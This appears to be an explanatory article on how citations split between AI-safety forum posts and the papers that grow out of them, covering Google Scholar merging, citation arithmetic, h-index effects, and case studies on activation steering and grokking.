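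The requirement for a full name is awkward for people who post under usernames, as JanB did. A page could list the username as a name, and Scholar might well index the page.

The subject came up again on LessWrong in 2026, when one user said that the lack of a citation tool was a good part of why policy reports neglect forum research, but conceded that most AI posts are not fit to cite in them. The same user liked the idea of adding Google Scholar tags but wondered whether to limit them to curated posts, which the site's editors select and promote. Another commenter saw no problem with tagging every post, since uncited posts do no harm and LessWrong would add only about 100,000 pages to an index of hundreds of millions. That seems right about Google's storage, but it is unclear whether Google would still consider the site mainly scholarly if all of those pages were tagged.

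Three years after the first complaint, the forums still had no citation button. A commenter who could accept changes to the site's code thought a citation button and a PDF export were reasonable, and offered to review the work if somebody else did it. The same commenter was unsure how to obtain DOIs or whether they mattered, and another replied that a title, a link and the authors' names would be enough. Nobody in the discussion mentioned any Google Scholar tags or DOIs already in place.

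A DOI can bring a text into the registries from which OpenAlex takes its records, and a text doesn't need peer review to get one. *The case for citation count ranges*, for example, is a blog post with a DOI on Rogue Scholar, an archive of research blogs. But a DOI would only give a forum post its own record. If Okafor's post and the paper had different DOIs, OpenAlex would still have to match them by title and author, which could fail if the title had changed. The post's citations would then be recorded, but separately from the paper's.

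### Four records for one paper

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), has at least four versions: a preview on the forums under a nearly identical title, an arXiv preprint, a workshop paper at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), and the conference paper at NeurIPS.

ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, has separate entries for the two conference texts:

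| | Workshop paper | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | ICML 2024 workshop | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Title | The same | The same |
| Second author | Oscar Balcells Obeso | Oscar Obeso |
| Abstract | Lacks one sentence of the later abstract | Has one more sentence |
| DOI in the catalogue | None | Yes |

Software should be able to group these entries easily because they share a title, have similar abstracts and list seven authors in the same order. A strict comparison of author lists could fail to match them, though, because the second author's name differs slightly. The catalogue gives no DOI for the workshop paper, so OpenAlex would have to compare titles and authors. Google Scholar should group the entries under its policy on versions, with the NeurIPS text as the primary version if Scholar can read that text.

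A reference may not contain enough information to tell the versions apart. For example, a bibliography entry that lists Arditi and colleagues, the title and the year 2024, but no venue, fits the workshop paper and the NeurIPS paper equally well. A database that counts the two versions separately would have to assign such citations partly by guesswork, while a merged count avoids this problem.

Because the forum preview's title is so close to the paper's, Google Scholar may treat a reference to the preview as a slightly wrong reference to the paper and add it to the paper's count. That would help the authors, and it would be reasonable because the preview reports the same work, but the count wouldn't show that some people had cited a forum post. If the software distinguishes the two, the preview may get a citation-only record, which the authors could merge with the paper's record in their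 profiles. Scopus and Web of Science would credit the NeurIPS paper only with references they match to it, and would keep references to the preview and the preprint separate.

Garrabrant's post has a very different title from its paper, so it is less likely to be mistaken for the paper. A change of title therefore determines both whether software merges two versions and whether forum citations count toward the paper or appear on a separate record.

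### What a merged count should be

The subtraction from the invented case works for any two versions. If they have *a* and *b* citing papers, and *c* papers cite both, the merged count is

a + b − c

In an example on Google Scholar's help page, a version with 27 citations is merged with one that has 4. The merged record has 30 citations rather than 31 because one paper cites both versions. A correctly merged count can never be lower than the larger of the two original counts, and Google Scholar asks authors to report any that is.

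The merged count for three versions is the sum of their citation counts, minus the overlap of each pair, plus the number of papers that cite all three. In the invented case, the preprint had 50 citations, the conference version 38 and the post 20, for a total of 108. No paper cited both the preprint and the conference version, but 8 cited the post and one of the other two, so the merged count is 108 − 8 = 100.

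There are other ways to combine counts. van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *h-Index Manipulation by Undoing Merges*, compare three measures:

- sumCite adds the counts of all versions, so a paper that cites two of them counts twice.
- unionCite counts each citing paper once. Google Scholar uses this measure.
- fusionCite also counts the versions of another work by the same author as one citing work, and ignores citations from one version of a work to another.

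The last point matters for forum work, because a paper that grew out of a post often cites it. Suppose four texts cite Okafor's post: Okafor's paper on the same result, the preprint and the conference version of Okafor's follow-up, and a paper by somebody else. The conference version also cites Okafor's paper on the result. If Okafor merges the post with that paper, sumCite gives 4 + 1 = 5. unionCite gives 4, because it counts the conference version only once. fusionCite gives 2, one for the follow-up and one for the other author's paper.

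The most sensible count here is two, because Okafor's paper is not a separate work that used the post. Manheim and Garrabrant's reference to *Goodhart Taxonomy* would likewise add an extra citation if someone merged the post and the paper under Google's measure. An error of one citation per pair hardly matters for a paper with hundreds of citations, but it could be noticeable for a post with five.

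Even fusionCite merges only the works in the author's own profile. If someone else's preprint and conference version both cite Okafor and the database lists them separately, they still count as two citations. To count works rather than texts, a database has to group the versions of each citing paper as carefully as those of each cited paper.

### Why merging can lower an author's h-index

The h-index is a common measure of a researcher's record. It is the largest number *h* such that the researcher has at least *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher with four papers that have four citations each has an h-index of 4. Merging two of their records can change it in either direction:

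| Citations before | h before | Merge | Citations after | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Two of the 4s, with no citing paper in common | 8, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | The two 2s, with no citing paper in common | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | The two 2s, with one citing paper in common | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3 |

In the top row, both versions of the same work counted toward the researcher's h-index. Merging them leaves only three records, so the h-index can't be higher than three, even though the merged record has eight citations. In the middle row, neither version had enough citations to count by itself, but the merged record does. The bottom row is the same except that one paper cites both versions. The merged record counts that paper only once, which leaves it with too few citations to raise the h-index.

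An author who cared only about the h-index would merge a little-cited post with a little-cited paper and leave a popular preprint separate from its popular conference version. Choosing which papers to merge can be hard for an author with many of them. *On Google Scholar H-Index Manipulation by Merging Articles* (2014) proves that if authors may merge any papers they like, even raising the index by one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Under Google's measure, the problem becomes easy when authors merge only versions of the same paper and each paper has only a few versions.

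van Bevern and colleagues studied the reverse, authors who undo correct merges, perhaps just before an evaluation. They show that finding the best merges to undo is easy under Google's measure. To see how much an author could gain, they used the Google Scholar profiles of 34 AI researchers, collected between November 2014 and January 2015. Twelve came from the 2011 and 2013 editions of "AI's 10 to Watch", a magazine's list of promising young researchers, and 22 were early-career authors at IJCAI, an AI conference. The team simulated the merges by joining papers whose titles had enough words in common, then let software look for the most profitable ones to undo.

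| Group | Profiles | Could raise their h-index | Median gain among those who could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to Watch, 2011 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 to Watch, 2013 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| IJCAI, 2013 | 22 | 7 | 2 |

Most of the less senior researchers who could gain anything reached the maximum by undoing one or two merges. The 2011 group had the most citations and the most to gain. This makes sense because popular papers are more likely to have two versions that each clear the threshold.

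These numbers are rough because the merges were simulated. The team merged two papers if shared words made up at least 40% of the distinct words in their titles. "Goodhart Taxonomy" and "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" share only one word out of six, about 17%, even if "Goodhart" and "Goodhart's" count as the same word, so the simulation would have missed that pair. It would also have merged some separate papers on similar subjects. Undoing such a merge would correct the profile rather than inflate it, so part of the apparent gain may be legitimate.

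An evaluator who suspects an author of merging unrelated papers can check the titles, but it is harder to prove that an author has undone a merge. Van Bevern and colleagues point out that the author can always claim to have been too busy to tidy the profile, or not to know how it works. Such a claim may well be true for a forum author whose post, preprint and conference paper all have different titles.

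## How references divide between a post and its later paper

A database can count only what authors put in their bibliographies. Authors who know both a post and its paper can cite the post, the paper or both. Three numbers describe what they do:

- P: papers that cite only the post
- A: papers that cite only the later paper, whether as a preprint or a conference version
- B: papers that cite both

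The work has P + A + B citing papers in all. Two shares follow from this:

post's share = (P + B) / (P + A + B)

share lost = P / (P + A + B)

The post's share is the proportion of citing papers that cite the post, whether or not they also cite the paper. The share lost is the proportion that cite only the post, which a count of the paper's citations would miss. In the invented example of 100 papers, P is 12, A is 80 and B is 8, so the post's share is 20% and the share lost is 12%. The difference is the eight papers that cite both versions. They show that people still use the post, but the paper's count already includes them.

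At best, a database reports one count for the post, P + B, and another for the paper, A + B, but not P or B separately. In the invented case, the two counts are 20 and 88. If nobody had cited both versions, the share lost would be 20/108, or 18.5%. If everyone who cited the post had also cited the paper, it would be zero. Between these extremes, the post's share rises only from 18.5% to 22.7%. The two counts are therefore good enough to estimate how often authors cite the post, but nearly useless for estimating how many citing papers a count of the paper's citations misses.

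Finding that out requires reading the bibliographies of a fair sample of papers, such as all the papers on a subject that mention the technique by name. Google Scholar's list of papers citing the later paper is not a fair sample. Every text on that list cites the later paper, unless Google has mixed in some references to the post, so P comes out at or near zero however many papers cite only the post.

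The sample also has to be fairly large. If 12 papers in a random sample of 100 cite only the post, the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. If none in a sample of 60 do, the true share is probably below 5%.

### What moves the shares

Until the paper exists, every reference has to go to the post, and the share lost is 100%. Suppose *n* papers cite the work before the paper appears and *m* papers cite it afterwards, and a fraction *q* of the later ones cite only the post. Then

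share lost = (n + qm) / (n + m)

With six early papers and a *q* of 4%, the share falls quickly:

| Later citing papers | Papers that cite only the post | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 50 | 8 | 14% |
| 500 | 26 | 5% |

Any figure for the share lost therefore needs a date. The gap between post and paper matters most for work that attracts attention early and then fades. If a technique keeps gaining users, the early references soon make little difference, and the share approaches *q*, which depends on which version authors choose to cite when both are available.

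The gap can also affect papers published after it has closed. People often write the related work section months before they finish a paper, and may not check whether a post they cited has since become a preprint.

Readers who check whether a post has a later paper are less likely to find it if the title has changed. Someone who searches for the post's title will find the post and may never learn about the paper. The post's authors can prevent this by adding a link to the paper.

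Authors also copy bibliography entries from other papers, their own earlier work or a search engine, which keeps old references in use. Surveys are a likely source because they collect a field's references in one place. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that control a model by changing its internal representations. Newcomers could copy dozens of entries from a survey like this, and if an entry cites the post rather than the later paper, their papers will too.

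Sometimes a researcher cites the post for something that only it contains, such as Garrabrant's advice on mitigation. These references should continue as long as anyone uses that material, whatever happens to the paper. If the researcher also cites the paper, the reference adds to B and the paper loses no citation. The other three causes mostly add to P.

### The activation addition post

*Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* is one of the better-known posts to become a paper. It presents a way to change what a language model writes without training it. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* tag page lists the post with a date of 13 May 2023, 439 points from readers and 98 comments.

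A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token, which is a word or part of one, as a long list of numbers called activations. The technique changes these numbers while the model is running, in four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one chosen layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second.
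3. Subtract one from the other. The difference, h₊ − h₋, is the *steering vector*.
4. Run the model on the user's own prompt. At the chosen layer, add a multiple of the steering vector to the activations, then let the model continue as usual.

If h stands for the activations of the user's prompt, the model continues from

h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength of the change. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, the paper that grew out of the post, give an example with the prompt "I hate you because". Left alone, the model completed it with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote that "you are so beautiful" and that it wanted to be with the person forever.

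Other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but they found the vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train neural networks. Activation addition needs only two prompts and a subtraction, so a person can try a new vector in minutes.

Readers wanted a paper almost immediately. One commenter asked whether the authors would put the work on arXiv, since it was already close to the right format. Another said a DeepMind reading group had just discussed it and people there were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv. One of the authors replied that an arXiv version was coming and that they were working with Gavin Leech to publish the results as a conference paper.

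The comments also contain some original research. The authors had spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and had not found one. A reader then built one from sentences that begin in English and end in French, and it made a small version of GPT-2 produce text that looked vaguely French. One of the authors tried it on GPT-2-XL and found that neither model could write coherent French even when prompted in it. Anyone who wants to credit the reader's method has to cite the post.

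### What the paper added

The preprint came out on 20 August 2023, 99 days after the post, under the title "Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization". A second forum post, *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, summarizes the tests that the authors had added to go beyond "the striking text samples" of the first:

- Prediction: they took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words to do with weddings, and measured how well the model predicted them with and without a "weddings" vector. The vector improved the predictions more in documents with more wedding words.
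- Choice of layer: they added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn and generated 200 completions each time. It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.
- General knowledge: they tested whether the vector made the model worse at filling in missing words in factual sentences. It had almost no effect.
- Speed: they timed models of different sizes and found that the extra running time, as a percentage, was smaller for larger models.

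These tests give the claim about control much more support, although the first three rely mainly on a single vector. The summary says that the first result generalizes to other vectors.

The paper is a version of the post by the four tests for whether two texts are the same work. Turner, Thiergart, David Udell, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid worked on both, and Leech joined them for the paper. The central claim of both is that adding the difference between two prompts' activations steers the model. The list of contributions in the summary also credits Udell with the "LW post which formed the basis for the paper". Some of the paper's evidence is new, as it was for the Goodhart paper.

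The authors renamed the paper on 10 October 2024, so the work now has three titles:

| Text | Date | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 13 May 2023 | Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector |
| Preprint | 20 August 2023 | Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization |
| Same preprint, retitled | 10 October 2024 | Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering |

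Software that used a matching rule like van Bevern and colleagues' 40% threshold for simulated merges would treat the preprint's two titles as one work and the post as another. The preprint's titles share four out of nine words, or 44%. The post's title shares only "steering" and "activation" with either of them, or 17% of the words for the first title and 18% for the second.

The technique has also changed names. The authors first called it "algebraic value editing", then dropped the name because it implied too much about what the vectors do. The paper introduced the abbreviation ActAdd.

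### How the paper's claims changed

The later versions differ from the first in content as well as title. The authors added tests on newer models, including tests of whether steering can make a model's output less toxic or turn a negative film review into a positive one. One arXiv version reported state-of-the-art (SOTA) results on both tasks. In the version that Leech labels "ICLR 2025", Turner and colleagues write that the method "does not achieve SOTA". They explain that it had at first appeared to, but stronger methods had since come out and their own standardized tests were less favorable.

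The results for that version, on Llama models with about eight billion parameters, show how far behind it was:

| Task | Without steering | Activation addition | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, lower is better | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity on posts from the forum /pol/, lower is better | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Reviews turned from positive to negative, higher is better | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
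| Reviews turned from negative to positive, higher is better | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |

On /pol/, steering also made the text much less fluent, which none of the other methods did to anything like the same degree.

A reference to the preprint is therefore less specific than it looks. An author who cites it for state-of-the-art detoxification may have read a version that supports the claim, while a reader who follows the reference may open one that withdraws it. P, A and B count all versions of the paper together, so they can't show this difference. The basic finding that the vectors steer the model is in every version and has held up.

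### Its conference history

The authors submitted the paper to at least two conferences. They thank an anonymous ICML reviewer for "extremely thoughtful comments" in an arXiv version, which implies that they submitted it to ICML. Leech's personal website has a copy of the ICLR 2025 version and links to an ICLR submission page on OpenReview.

Neither fact means that a conference accepted the paper. ICLR makes rejected submissions public too, so the link shows only that the authors submitted the paper. Leech's website classes the work as a preprint and mentions no acceptance. "ICLR 2025 version" is best read as the name of a submitted text, and it isn't enough reason to list the paper as published at ICLR.

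The activation addition case therefore compares a post with a preprint. The arXiv page, the formal layout or the extra tests could each be enough to make authors cite the preprint instead of the post, even without peer review.

### Inference-Time Intervention cites the post

In June 2023, between the post and the preprint, Li, Patel and colleagues described a similar technique in *Inference-Time Intervention*. To make language models answer more truthfully, they first trained simple classifiers to find which of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted the activity of those heads in the truthful direction while the model was writing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's combined score for truthful and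 informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The paper's bibliography lists the steering post with its title, five authors and the year, but no website, link or other place of publication. The entry belongs in P, since the preprint did not exist yet and the paper could only cite the post. The paper is therefore a good example of how early references go to a post, but it is not evidence of which version authors prefer.

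The citation also isn't strong evidence that the post influenced the paper. Li and colleagues mention the post once, in a sentence on earlier work, as an example of using hand-selected vectors to change a model's style. Turner and colleagues later wrote that Li's team had developed its method independently of theirs. If so, Li's team would probably have done the same work without the post.

The entry for the post misspells Thiergart's name as "Theirgart" and lists one author only as "M, M.", presumably Monte MacDiarmid under a shortened forum name. If both appear in a later paper's bibliography, its authors almost certainly copied the entry from Li and colleagues or from a shared source.

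Some of the other entries also look copied or automatically exported. In two of them, the web addresses have a space after every full stop, which hardly anyone would type by hand. Reference managers make it easy to reuse such entries without looking at them again.

The same bibliography contains two more forum posts. Li and colleagues list one, on how new models performed on TruthfulQA, as published "In *AI Alignment Forum*", as if the forum were a conference. They again give no place of publication for the other, Fabien Roger's "What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find". Someone who searched bibliographies for "Alignment Forum" or "LessWrong" to estimate how often machine learning papers cite forum posts would find only one of the three.

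### Later papers on steering

By 2026, researchers treated activation addition as a standard early method, and most of them cited it in a form that could refer to either the post or the paper. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (January 2026) cites "Turner et al. (2023)" in its text. The same name and year appear in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (February 2026), *From Weights to Activations* (April 2026) and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026).

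Turner is first author on both the post and the preprint, and both are from 2023. The retitled preprint is from 2024, but people who date a preprint by its first appearance would still write 2023. A short citation such as "Turner et al., 2023" therefore fits all three titles, and readers need the full bibliography entry to tell which one is meant. The sparse autoencoder paper had the opposite problem, because a change of first author made one work look like two.

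*A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (May 2024) refers to "Activation Addition" in its text, with a numbered citation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) lists the preprint in its bibliography under its new title, "Steering language models with activation engineering".

| Citing paper | Date | How it refers to the work | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | June 2023 | Title of the post | Post only |
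| *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* | May 2024 | "Activation Addition" and a number | Probably the preprint |
| *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* | January 2026 | Turner et al. (2023) | Either |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | February 2026 | Turner et al., 2023 | Either |
| *From Weights to Activations* | April 2026 | "ActAdd" and Turner et al., 2023 | Probably the preprint |
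| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | June 2026 | Turner et al., 2023 | Either |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | November 2026 | New title of the preprint | Preprint, perhaps with the post |

The two "probably" verdicts are based on wording. *From Weights to Activations* uses the abbreviation ActAdd, which was introduced with the later paper. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* describes the method as taking "activation differences resulting from pairs of prompts", which is very close to the ActAdd authors' own summary of that paper. Both are only clues, because people also pick up names and phrases from each other's papers without reading the original.

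Only two of the seven papers can be placed with confidence, and one of those had no preprint to cite. The sample is a small, non-random set of papers on steering, so it can't support an estimate of P, A or B. It does show that a paper from outside the forums cited the post within about a month of its appearance, and that at least one bibliography used the preprint's new title by late 2026. This evidence is equally consistent with authors switching from the post to the preprint once they could and with a tenth of later papers still citing only the post.

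All four of the 2026 papers with the short citation cite the work for the general idea of steering through activations or for subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. The forum post from May 2023 already contained both. None of the citing passages mentions the wedding tests, the toxicity results or the running time, though the extra experiments may have persuaded some authors that the technique deserved a citation.

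When a paper cites the preprint for the basic method, it credits a result that the post had already reported. If most citations of the preprint are of this kind, counting only references to the post would greatly understate the post's influence.

### Preprints cited long after publication

Authors don't always update a reference when a more official version becomes available. Preprints that became conference papers are a useful comparison, because there are many more of them than forum posts that became papers.

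Li and colleagues' bibliography has 50 entries, and 32 of them name arXiv as the place of publication. Some of those papers had no other version at the time, but many did:

| Paper cited as an arXiv preprint in June 2023 | Conference version |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | ACL 2017 |
| BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline | ACL 2019 |
| Plug and play language models | ICLR 2020 |
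| TruthfulQA | ACL 2022 |
| Chain of thought prompting | NeurIPS 2022 |

The TriviaQA paper had been in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, for almost six years. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on the TruthfulQA benchmark, so they were almost certainly familiar with it, but they cited the preprint.

*How Far Can You Steer?*, by contrast, gives full conference details, with page numbers, for two 2024 papers on steering. It cites the arXiv version of a paper from February 2026, which may well have had no other version yet. Research teams clearly differ in their habits, but one bibliography of each kind is not enough to show which habit is more common.

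Comparing the papers on steering shows how this divides references to a single work:

| Work | One form | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Editing models with task arithmetic | Ilharco et al., 2022, in Li and colleagues | Ilharco et al., 2023, in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* |
| Marks and Tegmark on how models represent truth | 2023, in *From Weights to Activations* | 2024, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* |
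| Contrastive activation addition | Rimsky et al., in *From Weights to Activations* | Panickssery et al., in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* |

In the first two rows, the earlier year matches the preprint and the later year matches the conference version. *From Weights to Activations* came out two months after *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* but gives the earlier year for Marks and Tegmark. In the last row, the first author's surname differs because Nina Panickssery published the work as Nina Rimsky, so databases have to match both names to one person. These differences don't affect P, since all the references go to papers, but they matter to anyone who relies on the citation count of a single record.

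The problem extends beyond machine learning. The Leiden Madtrics post, which covers scholarly publishing in general, found hundreds of shadow citations for some preprints. Some of these citations must date from before publication, when authors had only the preprint to cite, so the total does not show how many authors kept citing the preprint afterwards. Separating the two groups would require comparing the date of each citing paper with that of the published version, allowing for the months it takes to write and review a paper.

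There are several plausible reasons for citing a preprint after its publication:

- The author read the preprint when it was new and saved the reference then.
- The author copied the entry from another bibliography or from a search engine.
- The preprint is free, while some publishers charge for the final version.
- The two texts are so similar that the choice hardly seems to matter.

Paywalls can't explain the examples in machine learning, because ACL, ICLR and NeurIPS all put their papers online for free. The similarity between versions probably explains much of why people cite the older one. Klein and colleagues found very little difference between most preprints and their journal articles, so citing the preprint rarely misleads readers.

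Authors who reuse saved or copied bibliography entries will probably keep citing forum posts, as they do arXiv preprints. Similarity between the two versions probably won't keep a post cited, at least where the paper contains experiments that the post lacks, as the activation addition paper does. Authors may also feel more pressure to replace a forum post than an arXiv preprint, since JanB was probably right that reviewers find arXiv more credible. Citing TriviaQA from arXiv is common practice, but an author who cites LessWrong may expect a reviewer to object.

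The rate at which authors keep citing preprints therefore shouldn't be applied to forum posts. If habit is the stronger influence, the papers that cite only the steering post should come mostly from people who had cited it before August 2023, or who copied the citation from those people. Searching for the misspelling "Theirgart" could help identify copied citations.

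## What it takes to turn a post into an accepted paper

JanB, who wanted more forum posts on arXiv, thought in 2022 that submitting one could take less than an hour if the post already looked like a research article. Other forum authors reported spending 100 hours or more turning a post into a paper, and arXiv rejected some of those papers.

For an author who is new to arXiv, the full route has six steps:

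1. Rewrite the post in the form of a research paper, including a section on related work.
2. Add experiments or proofs where the post only suggests a conclusion.
3. Find an established arXiv author who will give an endorsement.
4. Choose an arXiv category.
5. Get past arXiv's moderators.
6. Submit the paper to a conference and answer the reviewers.

### Endorsement, category and moderation

In 2022, an academic email address was often enough to submit to arXiv without an endorsement. arXiv ended this exemption on 21 January 2026. Submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field unless they have already posted in the same section (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

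The change makes little difference to independent researchers, who mostly had no academic address. Newcomers at universities lost an advantage, though they probably still find it easier to meet someone who can endorse them. Forum authors can also ask each other for endorsements. In 2022, JanB offered to endorse people or help them find an endorser.

A paper's arXiv category affects who reads it and who moderates it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised forum authors to put conceptual pieces in "Computers and Society". He thought technical work on deep learning should go under machine learning, computer vision or language, and not only under artificial intelligence. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv but none in computer science, pointed out that categories that attract more junk also have stricter moderation. A paper listed in several categories is subject to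 the moderators of each. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category later grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a biologist who opposes arXiv's latest limits.

arXiv moderators expect original research, a neutral tone, and carefully prepared sections, figures and references. They may decline course projects and research proposals, and they give rejected authors no feedback. Authors can appeal, but arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first. It also looks more closely at later submissions from authors it has rejected.

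Forum authors disagreed about how strict arXiv's moderators were. One said the moderators had refused AI safety work and were especially hostile to independent researchers without a PhD. David Manheim, who co-wrote the Goodhart paper, had posted papers without an affiliation and never had trouble. He guessed that the moderators were unlikely to object to an alignment post with more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong.

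### The grokking post

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) is the best-known counterexample to Manheim's guess. arXiv rejected the post twice. It has 106 points on the Alignment Forum, although some may have come later.

*Grokking* is when a neural network that has already memorized its training examples does badly on new ones for a long time, then quickly learns to solve them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, studies grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network's task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on most of the others until it had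 gone through the training data about 10,000 times.

Neel Nanda examined the trained network and worked out how it did the sum. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, it uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

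cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term is largest when c is the correct remainder. A wrong answer can come close to the maximum at one frequency, but the network adds up five, and no wrong answer comes close at all of them. The network's error rose sharply when the team removed any of these five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

Knowing the algorithm also let them see when the network learned it. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training examples, which they called the excluded loss. The removal should barely affect a network that relies on memorization, but should greatly increase the error of one that relies on the algorithm. The excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the network improved on new examples. The network had been building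 the algorithm gradually, and the sudden improvement came when it lost what it had memorized.

Nanda first printed the web page to a PDF and uploaded it, but arXiv rejected it. Hendrycks suspected the formatting was the problem, since Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the content. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning papers use. arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation, and Nanda gave up for the time being. He saw this as evidence against the idea that putting posts on arXiv was easy.

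The extended paper went on arXiv in January 2023, five months after the post. ICLR accepted it that year as a "top 25%" paper, and Nanda and colleagues gave a talk on it there.

### What changed between the post and the paper

The paper is a version of the post in the sense used for the Goodhart paper. Both of the post's authors worked on it, and it explains grokking with the same algorithm. But three other people joined them, and the statement of contributions in the paper gives a good idea of what each one added:

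- **Framing:** Jacob Steinhardt suggested presenting the result as a way of finding "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly before a network suddenly improves. Nanda had already tracked some of these in the post, including the excluded loss, but they now became the paper's main subject and gave it its title.
- **Other networks:** Lawrence Chan checked how far the results held for networks with other random starting points, designs, prime numbers and training methods. Jess Smith also ran experiments of this kind.
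- **Another measure:** Chan used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to track how strongly the network's weights became concentrated on a few frequencies.
- **Speculation:** some of the more interesting speculation moved to Appendix E, which Nanda regretted.

The paper also has a related work section, which connects the result to research on sudden changes in neural networks, grokking, reverse-engineering networks and progress measures.

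In a later Alignment Forum review of the work, Nanda called peer review and academic conventions "very tedious and irritating". He also thought they had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, largely because of Chan, who did almost all of the work involved. The paper had more than 100 citations in less than a year, but Nanda called a decent chunk of them "semi-fake" because they served only to show that the field existed. He was unsure whether submitting to ICLR had been worth it.

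It isn't clear why arXiv accepted the paper after rejecting the post. Converting the post to LaTeX was not enough, since arXiv had rejected the LaTeX version too. By January the text had a conventional structure, more experiments and two authors from the University of California, Berkeley, whereas Nanda, Lieberum and Smith were independent researchers. Any of these differences could have led arXiv to accept the paper, or a different moderator could have handled the submission.

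### Hours and dollars

Replies to JanB's 2022 post include several other estimates of what a conversion costs:

| Forum work | Effort before conversion | Cost of conversion | Result at arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | Well under 300 hours on the post itself | About 100 hours | Accepted |
| Issa Rice's post on agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents reason | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim | Accepted |
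| Series from a project to model the risks of advanced AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, for a couple of thousand dollars | Accepted |
| Grokking post, before the extended paper | Not reported | About $200 for LaTeX | Rejected |

The 89 hours Rice spent on the conversion are the most reliable figure because Rice logged them at the time. Manheim put the combined total at about 150 hours, the top of the range based on his own estimate. Rice alone spent more than four times as long on the conversion as on writing the post, which took 20 hours. Those 20 hours don't include most of the reading and thinking behind the post, which happened during an earlier project.

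Manheim thought a good part of the conversion time improved Rice's paper, especially the time spent adding text, figures and citations. He didn't think adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins and diagram code improved it. The 100 hours spent on the Goodhart paper also included work on both new content and formatting.

JanB's estimate of under an hour is compatible with these longer figures because it covers formatting and uploading, while they cover turning a post into a finished paper. JanB allowed that a post that did not look like a research article might need more formatting. Holmes needed less than 15 minutes for each submission, but he was uploading finished papers.

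As a rule of thumb, Hendrycks thought that a post that took less than 300 hours to create should probably stay off arXiv, because a flood of half-formed ideas would annoy its moderators. Effort alone wouldn't be enough, since he said moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project.

The rule is stricter than arXiv's practice. arXiv accepted Rice's paper, which took about 170 hours at most, including writing the post and converting it. This comparison changes if the earlier reading and thinking count, but it is hard to say how much of that belongs to any one post.

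Steven Byrnes turned his blog series on the safety of brain-like AI into a PDF and hired someone to write the conversion scripts. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason, so he put it on OSF, a free repository for research. He thought the moderators might have disliked the casual tone, the funny pictures, the unusual mix of subjects with little mathematics, or the single-column layout made without LaTeX, which was the only one of these problems a better template would have fixed.

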